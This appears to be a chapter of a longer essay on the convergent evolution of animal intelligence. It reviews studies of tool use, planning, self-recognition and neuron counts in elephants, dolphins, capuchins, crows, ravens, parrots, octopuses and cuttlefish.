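Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools in the wild, mostly branches to swat flies. In *Cognitive Behaviour in Asian Elephants* (2001), Hart and colleagues gave captive elephants branches too long or bushy to swing easily, and many shortened the branches or pulled off side stems before using them. In *Water-Hose Tool Use and Showering Behavior by Asian Elephants* (2024), Urban and colleagues described a zoo elephant, Mary, who showered herself with a hose and adjusted her grip to reach different parts of her body.

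The closest match to Köhler's chimpanzees is Kandula, a young male elephant at the National Zoo in Washington. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder and colleagues (2011) hung food out of reach of three elephants and provided sticks. Kandula ignored the sticks, but after several sessions he suddenly rolled a large plastic cube under the food and stood on it. He later used other objects in the same way. The other two elephants never used objects to stand on.

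In *Elephants Know When They Need a Helping Trunk in a Cooperative Task*, Plotnik and colleagues (2011) gave 12 elephants a cooperation test first designed for chimpanzees. They looped a rope around a table of food so that two elephants had to pull the ends at the same time. If one pulled alone, the rope slid out. The elephants learned to wait up to 45 seconds for a partner. One young female found that she could stand on her end of the rope and let her partner do the pulling.

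Gordon Gallup invented the mirror test of self-recognition in 1970 by putting dye on the faces of anaesthetised chimpanzees, which later used a mirror to find and touch the marks. An early attempt with elephants failed, possibly because the mirror was small and outside the enclosure. For *Self-Recognition in an Asian Elephant*, Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006) put a very large mirror inside the enclosure of three females at the Bronx Zoo. One of them, Happy, repeatedly touched a white mark on her head and ignored an invisible control mark. The other two did not pass.

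One success in three is thin evidence, although chimpanzees often fail as well. The bigger problem is that it's unclear what the test measures. *If a Fish Can Pass the Mark Test* (Kohda et al., 2019) reported that cleaner wrasse, small reef fish, scraped at marks on their throats after seeing them in a mirror. Either these fish have some form of self-awareness or the test can be passed without it. Self-recognition also isn't one of Emery and Clayton's four abilities. The branches, the cube and the rope are better evidence of complex cognition than the mirror test.

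The common ancestor of elephants and humans almost certainly lacked anything close to these abilities. It was probably a small animal with a small brain, and most of its descendants, including shrews, hedgehogs and tenrecs, show nothing like an elephant's problem-solving. If the ancestor had these abilities, one lineage after another must have lost them. Benoit and colleagues (2019), in *Brain Evolution in Proboscidea*, estimated brain sizes from the skulls of extinct relatives of elephants and found that the early ones had small brains for their bodies. Elephant intelligence therefore appears to have evolved separately from human intelligence, although both lineages started with the brain of an early placental mammal.

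### Dolphins and whales

Dolphins split from our lineage around the same time, roughly 90 million years ago. Their nearest living relatives are hippos, and cows and deer are only slightly more distant relatives.

The strongest laboratory evidence comes from teaching animals to use symbols. Herman, Richards and Wolz (1984), in *Comprehension of Sentences by Bottlenosed Dolphins*, taught one dolphin an artificial language of gestures and another a language of computer-generated sounds. Both dolphins correctly carried out new instructions, including pairs of sentences that differed only in word order, such as one telling the dolphin to take the first object to the second and one telling it to take the second to the first. This is a good example of flexibility, because the dolphins applied rules to new combinations.

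In the same year Schusterman and Krieger reported similar successes in *California Sea Lions Are Capable of Semantic Comprehension*. Schusterman later argued that both species had probably learned a set of conditional rules, and that there was no need to speak of language or sentences. That seems a reasonable objection to the word "sentence", though applying a rule to new combinations still takes more than memorising responses.

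For *Mirror Self-Recognition in the Bottlenose Dolphin*, Reiss and Marino (2001) marked two dolphins at the New York Aquarium. Dolphins cannot touch a mark, so the experimenters recorded whether the animals went to a mirror and turned the marked part of the body towards it, which they did. Gallup never accepted this as equivalent to a chimpanzee touching its mark. As this case shows, adapting a test to a different body takes a lot of interpretation.

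Some bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia, carry sponges on their beaks, apparently for protection while they search the sea floor for fish. In *Cultural Transmission of Tool Use in Bottlenose Dolphins*, Krützen and colleagues (2005) used genetic data to show that nearly all the sponge carriers belonged to one maternal line, and concluded that calves learn the habit from their mothers. In *Manufacture and Use of Allogrooming Tools by Wild Killer Whales*, Weiss and colleagues (2025) reported that killer whales off the Pacific coast of North America make tools by breaking off lengths of kelp. The whales roll the kelp between their own body and a companion's, perhaps to clean the skin or strengthen a bond.

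Paul Manger has argued that whales and dolphins evolved large brains to produce heat in cold water, and in *Questioning the Interpretations of Behavioral Observations of Cetaceans* (2013) he maintained that the behavioural evidence does not set them apart from many other mammals. Marino and colleagues (2007) defended the opposite view in *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition*. I find the evidence on their tool use less impressive than the evidence from apes or elephants, as one would expect of animals without hands or a trunk. The evidence on learning and following novel instructions is stronger, but it comes from very few individuals.

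Fossils also give some support to a separate origin in dolphins. Marino, McShea and Uhen (2004) report in *Origin and Evolution of Large Brains in Toothed Whales* that toothed whales' brains became much larger relative to body size about 35 million years ago, and grew again in the dolphins' own branch about 15 million years ago. Early whales such as *Basilosaurus*, which already lived entirely in the sea, had no such enlargement. Any complex cognition in dolphins therefore probably evolved after their lineage split from ours.

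### Capuchin monkeys

Capuchins live in Central and South America, and their ancestors parted from ours around 40 million years ago. Some populations crack nuts by placing them on a flat stone and hitting them with another stone that may weigh a third as much as the monkey. In *Selection of Effective Stone Tools by Wild Bearded Capuchin Monkeys*, Visalberghi and colleagues (2009) offered wild capuchins artificial stones whose weight did not match their size. The monkeys picked the heavier ones, often after lifting or tapping them. This task is more natural than the trap tube, and capuchins did better on it, which suggests that they understand some physical properties of a hammer better than they understand holes in a tube.

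Capuchins also have an archaeological record. *Three Thousand Years of Wild Capuchin Stone Tool Use* (Falótico and colleagues, 2019) describes hammers and anvils up to about 3,000 years old from a site in north-eastern Brazil. The size and damage of the stones changed over time, probably because the monkeys switched between smaller and larger foods. *Wild Monkeys Flake Stone Tools* (Proffitt and colleagues, 2016) reports that capuchins smashed stones together and produced sharp flakes very like those that archaeologists attribute to early humans, but ignored the flakes. The record is therefore good evidence of a lasting habit but poor evidence that capuchins plan the shape of a tool.

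Capuchins pick up habits from each other even when there is no obvious benefit. Goldsborough and colleagues (2025), in *Rise and Spread of a Social Tradition of Interspecies Abduction*, reported that young male capuchins on a Panamanian island carried off infant howler monkeys. One male started it, and four others followed. Camera traps recorded at least 11 abducted infants, and the researchers saw no sign that the capuchins got food or play from them.

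Reader and colleagues concluded that high general intelligence had evolved at least four times among primates, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes. Fewer of these count as separate origins here, because the great apes are our own line, and baboons and macaques are so closely related that they may have inherited much of their ability from a shared ancestor. Capuchins are the clearest case of a separate origin. The common ancestor of capuchins and apes almost certainly did not crack nuts with stones, because most South American monkeys do not, and neither do many capuchins. Lefebvre (2013), in *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, suggests that our own large brains also owe something to this kind of convergent process, and are not just a continuation of a trend among apes.

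But that ancestor was already a monkey or something very like one, with grasping hands, good eyesight and a fairly large brain for its size. Capuchins therefore test only whether the last 40 million years or so of our ancestry needed unusual luck. Elephants and dolphins extend the test back to roughly 100 million years ago. Seed, Emery and Clayton (2009), in *Intelligence in Corvids and Apes*, mention hyaenas and dogs as other possible cases, but these are also placental mammals and would not extend the test any further back. Testing the earlier stretch, from the first simple brains to the first mammals, requires animals that are not mammals.

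## How close do crows, ravens and parrots come to apes?

Birds are the best-studied candidates for a separate origin of complex cognition. Their line split from ours roughly three times as long ago as the elephants' did. Corvids (crows, ravens, rooks, jays and magpies) and parrots (including macaws and cockatoos) have a reputation for cleverness. Birds lack a neocortex, the layered sheet that covers a mammal's forebrain, so if a raven can do what a chimpanzee does, complex cognition did not depend on a lucky innovation that only mammals had.

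### Hooks and bent wire

New Caledonian crows, which live in the south-west Pacific, use tools to get insects out of wood. To make a hooked tool, a crow breaks a side branch off a shrub and whittles the joint into a hook with its bill. Researchers know of no other non-human animal that makes hooks in the wild.

In 2002 a captive crow called Betty apparently invented a hook. She had to lift a small bucket of food out of a vertical tube. When her mate flew off with the hooked wire, she bent a straight piece of garden wire and used it to pull up the bucket. This seemed to show causal reasoning about an unfamiliar material, and it soon became a textbook example of animal intelligence.

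Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016), in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, suggested that Betty, who had lived in the wild as a young bird, may simply have followed a routine that her species already had. They watched 18 wild-caught crows make 85 hooked tools from plant stems, and ten of the birds deliberately bent the shaft. Most held the stick underfoot and pulled with the bill, but one wedged it upright in a hole and pulled it sideways, as Betty had done. Stems spring back, so a crow has to bend them much further than the shape it wants, and the same vigorous pull on soft wire produces a sharp bend.

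This doesn't prove that she lacked understanding. In later trials with aluminium strips, she bent straight pieces and partly straightened U-shaped ones. A fixed bending routine would not explain this so easily, although she developed these techniques over many attempts. Rutz and colleagues point out that the original experiment needed a simple control, a version of the task in which bending the wire was unnecessary. They consider rooks a stronger case because captive rooks also bent wire into hooks, and nobody has seen wild rooks use foraging tools despite extensive research.

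Making a hook is also an odd measure of general intelligence, because few people would consider a crow cleverer than a five-year-old who can't make one. According to *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, children fail the task up to the age of five, and most do not succeed until about eight.

Some of the crows' tool-making does seem to depend on learning. In some regions they cut stepped, tapering tools from the barbed leaves of pandanus trees. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, a review published in December 2025, notes that captive adults with no experience of these tools do not make them when given the leaves, even if they are proficient with sticks. Young crows watch their parents closely and take a year or more to reach adult skill. Crows of this species probably inherit a strong tendency to use sticks and build more elaborate techniques on it.

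A better test of reasoning is whether an animal can combine familiar tools in an unfamiliar order. *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* reports experiments in which crows had to use one tool to get another, then use the second to reach food, without being able to see one part of the problem from another. Saturn made no errors in 20 trials, and Triton was right in 16 of 20. The paper also reanalyses an earlier round of tests, leaving out trials in which a crow had inspected one apparatus with a tool in its bill before switching to another. Two birds still performed above chance, with 12 correct out of 14 and 14 out of 18, so they had probably decided what to do before they moved.

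### Planning for tomorrow

Earlier work on planning in corvids mostly involved hiding food. Scrub-jays, for example, store a kind of food in the place where they will lack it the next morning. Critics replied that this may be a specialised adaptation for food-hiding, which would tell us little about planning in general.

In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) therefore used two tasks that ravens do not perform in the wild. In one, a bird dropped a stone of a certain size into a box to release food. In the other, it traded a token to a person for food. Five hand-raised ravens took part, four in each task. They first learned how the stone or token worked, and that some other objects were useless. Later, when the box or the person was absent, an experimenter offered them a tray with the useful object and three distractors.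 In two of the four experiments, the tray also held a small, immediate treat.

| Delay before the object became useful | Treat on the tray | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 17 hours | No | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| Almost none | Yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

The ravens did at least as well as apes in comparable tool experiments, and better than orangutans, bonobos and chimpanzees at bartering. Their willingness to give up the treat depended on how long they would have to wait, which suggests that the stone and token were not just objects they liked. All the ravens also chose correctly on the first trial of each task, before they could have learned anything from the test. The chance of guessing all eight first choices correctly is about 1 in 65,000.

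The ravens had already learned that the stone and token led to food and the distractors didn't. Jonathan Redshaw and his colleagues objected that a bird could therefore pick the right object more often than chance because of past rewards, without considering the future.

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, turned this objection into a working model. The model keeps two kinds of memory: the value *v* of doing something in a given situation, and the value *w* of the situation itself. Suppose an animal in situation S performs behaviour B and ends up in situation S′, which has an inborn value *u*. Both memories then move a fraction α of the way towards the total value of S′:

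change in *v*(S, B) = α × [*u*(S′) + *w*(S′) − *v*(S, B)]

change in *w*(S) = α × [*u*(S′) + *w*(S′) − *w*(S)]

Lind set the learning rate α at 0.2, the value of the good food at 6 and the value of the small treat at 2. The first time a raven trades a token for good food, the sight of the person who takes the token gains 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 in value. With practice this value approaches 6, and picking up a token also gains value because it leads to that person. After the ravens' 35 training exchanges, picking up the token would be worth nearly 6. A bird that does nothing more than prefer higher values will then choose the token over the treat and appear to exercise self-control.

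Lind ran the model on 500 simulated animals. It underestimated how well the ravens did with the stone but reproduced the overall pattern, including the lower scores when a treat was available and the nearly perfect scores when there was no wait. It also predicted that the ravens would outperform the apes, because the apes in the study he simulated had less training and no chance to learn in advance that the distractors were useless. So the ravens' apparent advantage may partly reflect differences in training.

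Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) defended their interpretation in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* by defining flexible planning as making decisions about a future the animal cannot currently sense, in a domain for which it has no predisposition. Lind's model meets this definition even though it cannot imagine anything, so part of the disagreement is over what counts as planning.

Most vertebrates, and many invertebrates, are capable of both kinds of learning that Lind's model combines. If these tests require nothing more, ravens and apes may have inherited the ability from their common ancestor rather than evolving it separately. Kabadayi and Osvath point out that monkeys fail comparable tasks, which is hard to explain if any animal that learns by association can pass. But Lind's results show how much the outcome depends on training, so the monkeys' failure is not decisive.

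### A stricter test

To get past this dispute, researchers who had published opposing interpretations of animal planning designed an experiment together and registered the method in advance. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020), every tool had earned food in the past, so a crow could not succeed by picking the only object that had earned food before.

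The crows learned to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a collapsing platform and a hook with a food dispenser. They then learned a sequence with the tube. A crow saw the baited tube for a minute and moved to another compartment. Five minutes later it chose one object from a tray that held a ball and a piece of apple as well as the three tools, and ten minutes after that it could return to the tube. In the test, the researchers replaced the tube with the platform or the dispenser, which the crows had never encountered in this sequence. A crow that relied on recent rewards would have chosen the stick.

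Three of the four crows tested did well, with 9, 7 and 7 correct choices out of 10, where chance would give 2. The fourth got 3. Five other crows had dropped out during training, so three of the nine birds that started succeeded.

This is better evidence than the raven study, but it still doesn't show that the crows imagined the future. A crow could remember the apparatus it had just seen and pick the tool that went with it. Boeckle and colleagues also could not completely rule out some form of associative learning. They suggested removing or destroying the apparatus while the bird watches, in which case a crow that understood the situation should take the apple. Still, remembering which problem is coming and choosing a tool for it is more demanding than choosing an object because it used to bring food. Children under five have failed a similar test.

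### Ravens on the ape test battery

A single experiment can't show whether an animal is clever in general. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, by Pika and colleagues (2020), reports the broadest comparison so far. They adapted the tests that Herrmann and colleagues had given to apes and children so that birds could answer by pointing or pecking with their beaks. Eight hand-raised ravens did 15 tasks at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months old, though one stopped cooperating during the second round.

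The ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on quantities and on reading an experimenter's intentions, and slightly worse on causality and communication. They were clearly weaker at tracking hidden food as the experimenter moved it, which is surprising in a bird that depends on finding food it has hidden. The researchers suggest that the ravens may have seen the person handling the food as a competitor. Scores hardly changed between four and sixteen months of age, so either ravens develop these skills very early or the tasks are too easy to reveal later progress.

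The study tested only eight birds, from four sets of siblings, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between ravens and apes, and not finding one doesn't show that they are equal. Macaques and baboons also nearly match apes on this battery, so a raven that does the same may be no cleverer than a monkey.

The battery also tests only abilities that its designers thought to test in primates. In *Crows recognize geometric regularity* (Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder, 2025), two carrion crows learned to peck the odd one out among six shapes on a screen. They then saw sets of four-sided figures in which one had a displaced corner. Like people, the crows found the odd one more easily when the other figures were regular, such as squares, than when they were irregular. Baboons in an earlier study had not shown this pattern despite long training. The crow study tested a narrow perceptual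 skill in only two birds, but it suggests that corvid minds are not just smaller versions of primate minds.

### Parrots

Krasheninnikova and colleagues gave the ape battery to four species of parrot. The birds performed at chance on all six scales, and only a few species beat chance on particular tasks. This is a poor result, since many people consider parrots as clever as crows. However, the ravens worked with the two people who had raised them, while the parrots worked with ten familiar experimenters who hadn't raised them and four unfamiliar assistants. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the gap between ravens and parrots is due to the people involved rather than the birds' abilities.

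Parrots do much better on tasks that let them handle objects. *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?* also describes an attempt to repeat Betty's feat with Goffin's cockatoos, small Indonesian parrots that don't depend on tools in the wild or build nests from sticks. Three birds learned to bend straight wire into hooks, and four learned to straighten bent wire to push food from a horizontal tube. Rutz and colleagues' explanation for Betty's behaviour is much less plausible for the cockatoos, which have no known tool-bending routine.

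In *Flexible tool set transport in Goffin's cockatoos*, Osuna-Mascaró and colleagues (2023) gave ten cockatoos a box with a cashew behind a paper membrane. A bird had to tear the membrane with a short pointed stick and then fish out the nut with a longer, flexible tool. Seven worked this out. Some later carried both tools to the box together, mostly when there was a membrane to break. Some wild chimpanzees use a similar pair of tools to open a termite nest and then fish for the insects.

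Success on such tasks depends not only on reasoning but also on curiosity and a willingness to handle new objects, which cockatoos have in plenty. Still, the evidence that cockatoos can use unfamiliar tools is at least as strong as the evidence for crows. There is less evidence that parrots plan ahead.

### How can such small brains do this?

Crows, ravens and parrots seem to pack their neurons very densely. In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016) counted the neurons of 28 bird species using the isotropic fractionator. In this method, a researcher dissolves a piece of brain into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, stains the nuclei and counts them in small samples under a microscope. The researcher then uses an antibody to mark the nuclei that belong to neurons, and scales up from the samples to get the total for the whole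 piece.

Parrots and songbirds (the group that includes corvids) had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Corvids and parrots also had an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which includes the neocortex in mammals and the main cognitive areas in birds. A macaw has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque, even though its brain is the size of an unshelled walnut and the macaque's is about the size of a lemon (Vanderbilt University, *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’*, 2016).

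The table combines the bird counts of Olkowicz and colleagues with mammal counts that the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues made by the same method. The chimpanzee figures are estimates based largely on brain size and on neuron densities in other primates. The octopus figure is extrapolated from microscope counts that the zoologist J. Z. Young published in the 1960s, and it covers the whole nervous system, including the arms.

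| Animal | Brain mass | All neurons | Neurons in the pallium or cortex | Count or estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion | Count |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion | Count |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion | Count |
| Chimpanzee | about 400 g | about 28 billion | about 6 billion | Estimate |
| African elephant | 4,600 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | Count (one animal) |
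| Human | 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16 billion | Count |
| Common octopus | – | about 0.5 billion | has no pallium | Estimate |

Brain mass is a poor measure of cognition across distant groups. A raven's brain weighs about a sixth as much as a macaque's but has 70% as many neurons in the pallium. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but about 98% of them are in the cerebellum, which is best known for controlling movement. The elephant's cortex has about a third as many neurons as ours.

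Counting pallial neurons gives a more sensible order, with humans well ahead and the elephant close to the chimpanzee, but the count is not enough to determine how clever each animal is. The chimpanzee has about five times as many pallial neurons as the raven, yet the raven nearly matched it on the test battery. Ravens have also passed planning tests that monkeys with more pallial neurons have failed. The tests may be too coarse, or it may matter where the neurons are and how they connect.

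Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022), in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*, tested the idea that the location of neurons matters. They compared three corvids with pigeons, chickens and ostriches, which have the largest brains of any bird but no reputation for intelligence. An ostrich's forebrain is about three times as heavy as a crow's, but it has fewer than 30,000 neurons per milligram, against 100,000 to 200,000 in the smaller birds. As a result, the ostrich had 200 million pallial neurons in each hemisphere, while each corvid had more than 300 million. The difference was larger in two regions that combine information from several sources, where the corvids had twice as many neurons as the ostriches. Six species are too few to establish that these regions explain the corvids' abilities. A survey summarised in *Recent developments in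 parrot cognition* offers some support, since it found that bird species with more pallial neurons innovate more often.

The common explanation for the density is that flying animals need light heads. *Bird brains*, a commentary on the neuron counts, suggests that small, closely packed neurons may also communicate faster. In most mammals, brains with more neurons also have bigger neurons, so brain size grows faster than neuron count. Songbirds, parrots and primates largely avoid this, so they reached a similar way of adding neurons in brains with very different layouts. *NSF Workshop Report* also describes parallels in their circuits, but whether birds and mammals inherited those is a separate question.

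### One origin or two?

If corvids and parrots evolved their intelligence separately, birds provide two independent cases instead of one. Jarvis and colleagues (2014) compared whole genomes from 48 bird species in *Whole-genome analyses resolve early branches in the tree of life of modern birds* and found that parrots are the closest living relatives of perching birds, the huge group that includes corvids. Falcons are the next closest. The parrot and perching-bird lineages split very roughly 60 million years ago.

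The case that parrots and corvids evolved complex cognition separately rests on how rare it appears to be among their relatives. Few of the roughly 6,000 species of perching birds have shown abilities like those of ravens or New Caledonian crows. Shrikes and birds of paradise, which are close relatives of corvids, are not known for such abilities, though researchers have hardly tested them. If the common ancestor of parrots and corvids already had complex cognition, many lineages must have lost it.

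The brains of corvids and parrots also evolved differently. According to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*, parrots have 1.6 pallial neurons for every neuron in the cerebellum, songbirds about 1 and other birds 0.7. The midbrain region that connects the pallium to the cerebellum is enlarged in parrots but not in corvids. The two groups also mature at different speeds. Ravens and carrion crows pass most of the standard tests for tracking hidden objects at about 11 weeks, whereas the two parrot species tested took 18 or 19.

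But corvids and parrots may have inherited much of what they needed from their common ancestor. In *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, Kverková and colleagues (2022) reconstructed neuron numbers across reptiles, birds and mammals and found only four major increases relative to brain size in about 300 million years. One occurred at the base of a large group of land birds that includes parrots, perching birds, falcons and owls. Corvids and parrots would then both have inherited neuron-dense brains, and each would have needed only to evolve larger ones.

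Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *Innovative problem solving by wild falcons*, gave eight puzzles to wild striated caracaras, scavenging members of the falcon family in the Falkland Islands. The caracaras had never taken part in such tests, but they did about as well as tool-using parrots. Either flexible problem-solving evolved a third time, in falcons as well as in corvids and parrots, or the ancestor of all three groups was already better at it than most living birds.

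In the earlier calculation, each additional independent origin makes an average of 3 separate origins per planet 30 times more probable relative to an average of 0.1. Corvids and parrots should count as two origins only if they were independent, and they probably shared a dense, well-organised forebrain from the start. It is safer to count birds as one origin, starting from the ancestor they share with us. A second origin within birds is likely, but it tests only the last 60 million years or so, much as capuchins test only the later part of primate evolution.

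## What can octopuses and cuttlefish do, and how good is the evidence?

Birds and primates last shared an ancestor roughly 300 million years ago, and that animal already had a vertebrate brain. Cephalopods (octopuses, cuttlefish, squid and nautiluses) split from the vertebrate lineage much earlier. They are molluscs, like snails and clams, so any complex cognition in cephalopods evolved from a far simpler starting point. The evidence for such cognition is also thinner than it is for birds. Few laboratories keep cephalopods, most of the animals live for only a year or two, and several of the best-known results have drawn objections that later work has not settled.

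### Half a billion neurons

The common octopus has about half a billion neurons, more than twice as many as a rat. Roughly two thirds of the octopus's neurons are in its arms, which can do a lot without the brain. Barton and Barrett (2025) point out in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* that a severed arm keeps exploring its surroundings in complex ways. The brain forms a ring around the oesophagus and has 25 major lobes, according to *The Cephalopod Large Brain Enigma* (2018).

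The most important of these for learning is the vertical lobe, at the top of the brain. It has about 25 million neurons, about half of the central brain's total excluding the two large lobes behind the eyes. Octopuses are worse at forming memories after researchers remove this lobe.

Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2023), in *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe*, worked out part of its wiring. They cut a tiny block of tissue into 892 slices, each 30 nanometres thick, and imaged every slice with an electron microscope. They then used software and manual checking to follow nerve fibres from slice to slice. The 516 pieces of cell that they reconstructed had a combined length of 12.8 centimetres. Together with older cell counts, their results give this picture:

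| Part of the circuit | Approximate number | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Input fibres | 1.8 million | Bring in mainly visual information from a neighbouring lobe |
| Simple cells | 22 million | Each receives input from a single fibre |
| Complex cells | 400,000 | Each collects signals from dozens to hundreds of fibres |
| Output cells | 65,000 | Collect signals from both kinds of cell and send the result out of the lobe |

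Each input fibre connects to about 12 simple cells. Heavy use strengthens these connections for a long time, and Bidel and colleagues propose that this is how the octopus stores a memory. The complex cells probably inhibit the output cells in proportion to the overall level of activity. That would let a learned pattern stand out at any level of background activity, so an octopus could recognise the same scene in bright or dim light. *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe* (Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues, 2025) examines how the complex cells in the same tissue differ in shape.

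An insect's memory centre, the mushroom body, has a similar overall plan to the octopus's lobe. In both, a modest number of inputs spreads out over a much larger middle layer, which converges on a few outputs. But in a fruit fly each middle cell combines about six smell signals, so it responds to a particular mixture. The octopus's simple cells do not combine inputs, which Bidel and colleagues call unprecedented for a memory circuit of this kind. Fast signals also travel only forwards through the octopus's lobe, without the loops that are common in a mammal's hippocampus, which is essential to memory.

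These differences suggest that much of the circuit evolved separately, even if some of its cell types are older. However, the block came from one small part of the lobe, and the totals are accurate only if the rest is wired the same way. The octopus's vertical lobe has more than half as many neurons as a human hippocampus, but a raven's pallium has nearly 50 times as many as the lobe.

### The nautilus

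The nautilus helps to date when cephalopod brains became larger. Its lineage separated from that of the other living cephalopods about 422 million years ago, according to *Giant genome of the vampire squid* (2025). It still has an external shell, and it has no vertical lobe. Zimmer (2018) wrote in the *New York Times* that its brain is somewhat enlarged but that the animal is apparently nowhere near as intelligent as an octopus.

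Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, together called coleoids, probably evolved their large brains after their lineage split from that of the nautilus. If the common ancestor of all living cephalopods had already had a brain like an octopus's, the nautilus lineage must have lost most of it. Biologists could be more confident of this order of events if they knew more about what a nautilus can learn. *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* (2018) called for a fuller survey of the nautilus's abilities because, of the living cephalopods, it most resembles the presumed ancestor.

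Octopuses and cuttlefish have been evolving separately for roughly 250 million years, but they probably inherited an already enlarged brain from an early coleoid, so they should count as one origin of complex cognition rather than two. The case for cephalopod intelligence combines results from both, and nobody has shown that either animal has all the abilities described below.

### Learning by watching

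Fiorito and Scotto (1992), in *Observational Learning in Octopus vulgaris*, trained some octopuses to choose one of two objects that differed only in colour. Untrained octopuses watched them. Later, alone with the two objects, each observer consistently picked the colour its demonstrator had picked. The observers learned faster than the demonstrators had, and they kept choosing correctly for five days without further training.

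This result was surprising for an animal that lives alone and never meets its parents, and it started a dispute in the journal *Science*. According to Boal (1996), critics asked whether the octopuses had learned by observation or whether a simpler process, stimulus enhancement, could explain the result. In stimulus enhancement, an animal becomes more interested in an object because it has seen another animal interact with it. An octopus that sees another grab a red ball might then be drawn to red balls without understanding what the other was doing or why.

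The experiment cannot easily rule this out, because the observers only had to choose a colour. An octopus copying an unfamiliar technique, such as a way of opening a box, would be much stronger evidence. Studies of cuttlefish have not provided such evidence either. Boal et al. (2000) studied how cuttlefish become better at catching prey and concluded that observational learning did not explain the improvement.

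Earlier claims about flexible learning in octopuses have a similar weakness. In a reversal test, an animal learns that one of two shapes earns food, and then the experimenter switches the shapes. An animal that adjusts faster with each switch has learned something general about the task. Bublitz, Weinhold and colleagues (2017), in *Reconsideration of Serial Visual Reversal Learning in Octopus*, found that the earlier successes came from experiments whose procedures could have affected the result. Some experimenters gave the octopuses practice with the newly correct shape before testing them, some punished errors severely, and some might have given unintended cues.

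### Coconut shells

Finn, Tregenza and Norman (2009), in *Defensive tool use in a coconut-carrying octopus*, described wild veined octopuses in Indonesia that collect halves of coconut shells. An octopus tucks the shells under its body and walks off stiffly and awkwardly on the tips of its arms. The shells give it no protection on the way, but later it can hide inside one half or pull two halves together around itself.

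Finn and colleagues called this tool use because the octopus accepts a disadvantage now for a benefit later. It looks like planning, but it could also be an inherited routine. Many octopuses gather shells and stones around their dens, and the ancestors of the veined octopus may have carried large clam shells long before people threw coconuts into the sea. Betty the crow's use of wire raised the same doubt, but researchers could run further trials with her using new materials. Nobody has published a test of whether these octopuses choose shells to suit a future need, or leave them behind when they won't need them.

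### Waiting for a better meal

In *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (2021), Schnell, Boeckle and colleagues gave cuttlefish a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can have one sweet now or two later. A cuttlefish saw a piece of king prawn in one chamber and a live grass shrimp, which it preferred, in another. It could eat the prawn at once, but it got the shrimp only if it left the prawn alone until the shrimp's chamber opened. The wait began at 10 seconds and rose in 10-second steps.

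All six cuttlefish that took part waited for the shrimp, and their longest waits ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. Two others refused to take part. The University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks* compares these waits with those of chimpanzees, and adds that some of the cuttlefish turned away from the prawn, as if to distract themselves. The six also did a reversal test with a grey and a white marker, and those that had waited longer learned and adjusted faster.

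The evidence that cuttlefish can wait for better food is solid. The link between waiting and learning ability is less certain because it depends on six animals, and one unusually hungry or sluggish cuttlefish could have created or hidden it. Schnell and colleagues suggest that the ability to wait is a by-product of camouflage. A cuttlefish spends long periods motionless on the seabed to avoid predators and comes out only briefly to feed, so it does better if it waits for good prey. If that is right, waiting may be a specialised skill and only weak evidence of general intelligence. Ravens gave up a treat to keep a tool for later, which also requires knowing what the tool is for.

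### What, where and how long ago

The best evidence for complex cognition in cephalopods comes from a memory test first designed for scrub-jays. Episodic memory is a person's memory of particular events, such as last Tuesday's lunch. A cuttlefish cannot report whether it relives past events, so psychologists test for "episodic-like" memory. An animal passes if it can combine what happened, where and how long ago.

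Christelle Jozet-Alves and colleagues reported in 2013 that common cuttlefish could learn where and when to look for two foods. One place in the tank offered crab and another offered shrimp, which the cuttlefish preferred. Crab was available again after one hour but shrimp only after three, so a cuttlefish did best by returning to the crab's place after one hour and the shrimp's place after three. The animals learned this rule in about 21 trials on average.

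Schnell, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish*, repeated the test with two other foods, using six animals less than a year old and six nearly two, close to the end of a cuttlefish's life. In the main test the two places changed every day, so an animal had to remember that morning's meal rather than rely on habit. The experimenters put the food in the water only after the cuttlefish had chosen, so it could not see or smell the right answer. Young and old animals did equally well overall, and the old ones met the standard for success sooner. Humans and mice, by contrast, get worse at this kind of memory with age.

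An animal could perhaps judge the delay from its hunger, or from how faint the memory had become, without any sense of the past. It would still have to connect that cue with the right food and the right place for that day, which is more demanding than following a fixed preference. Two separate studies found this ability, so the evidence for it is fairly convincing.

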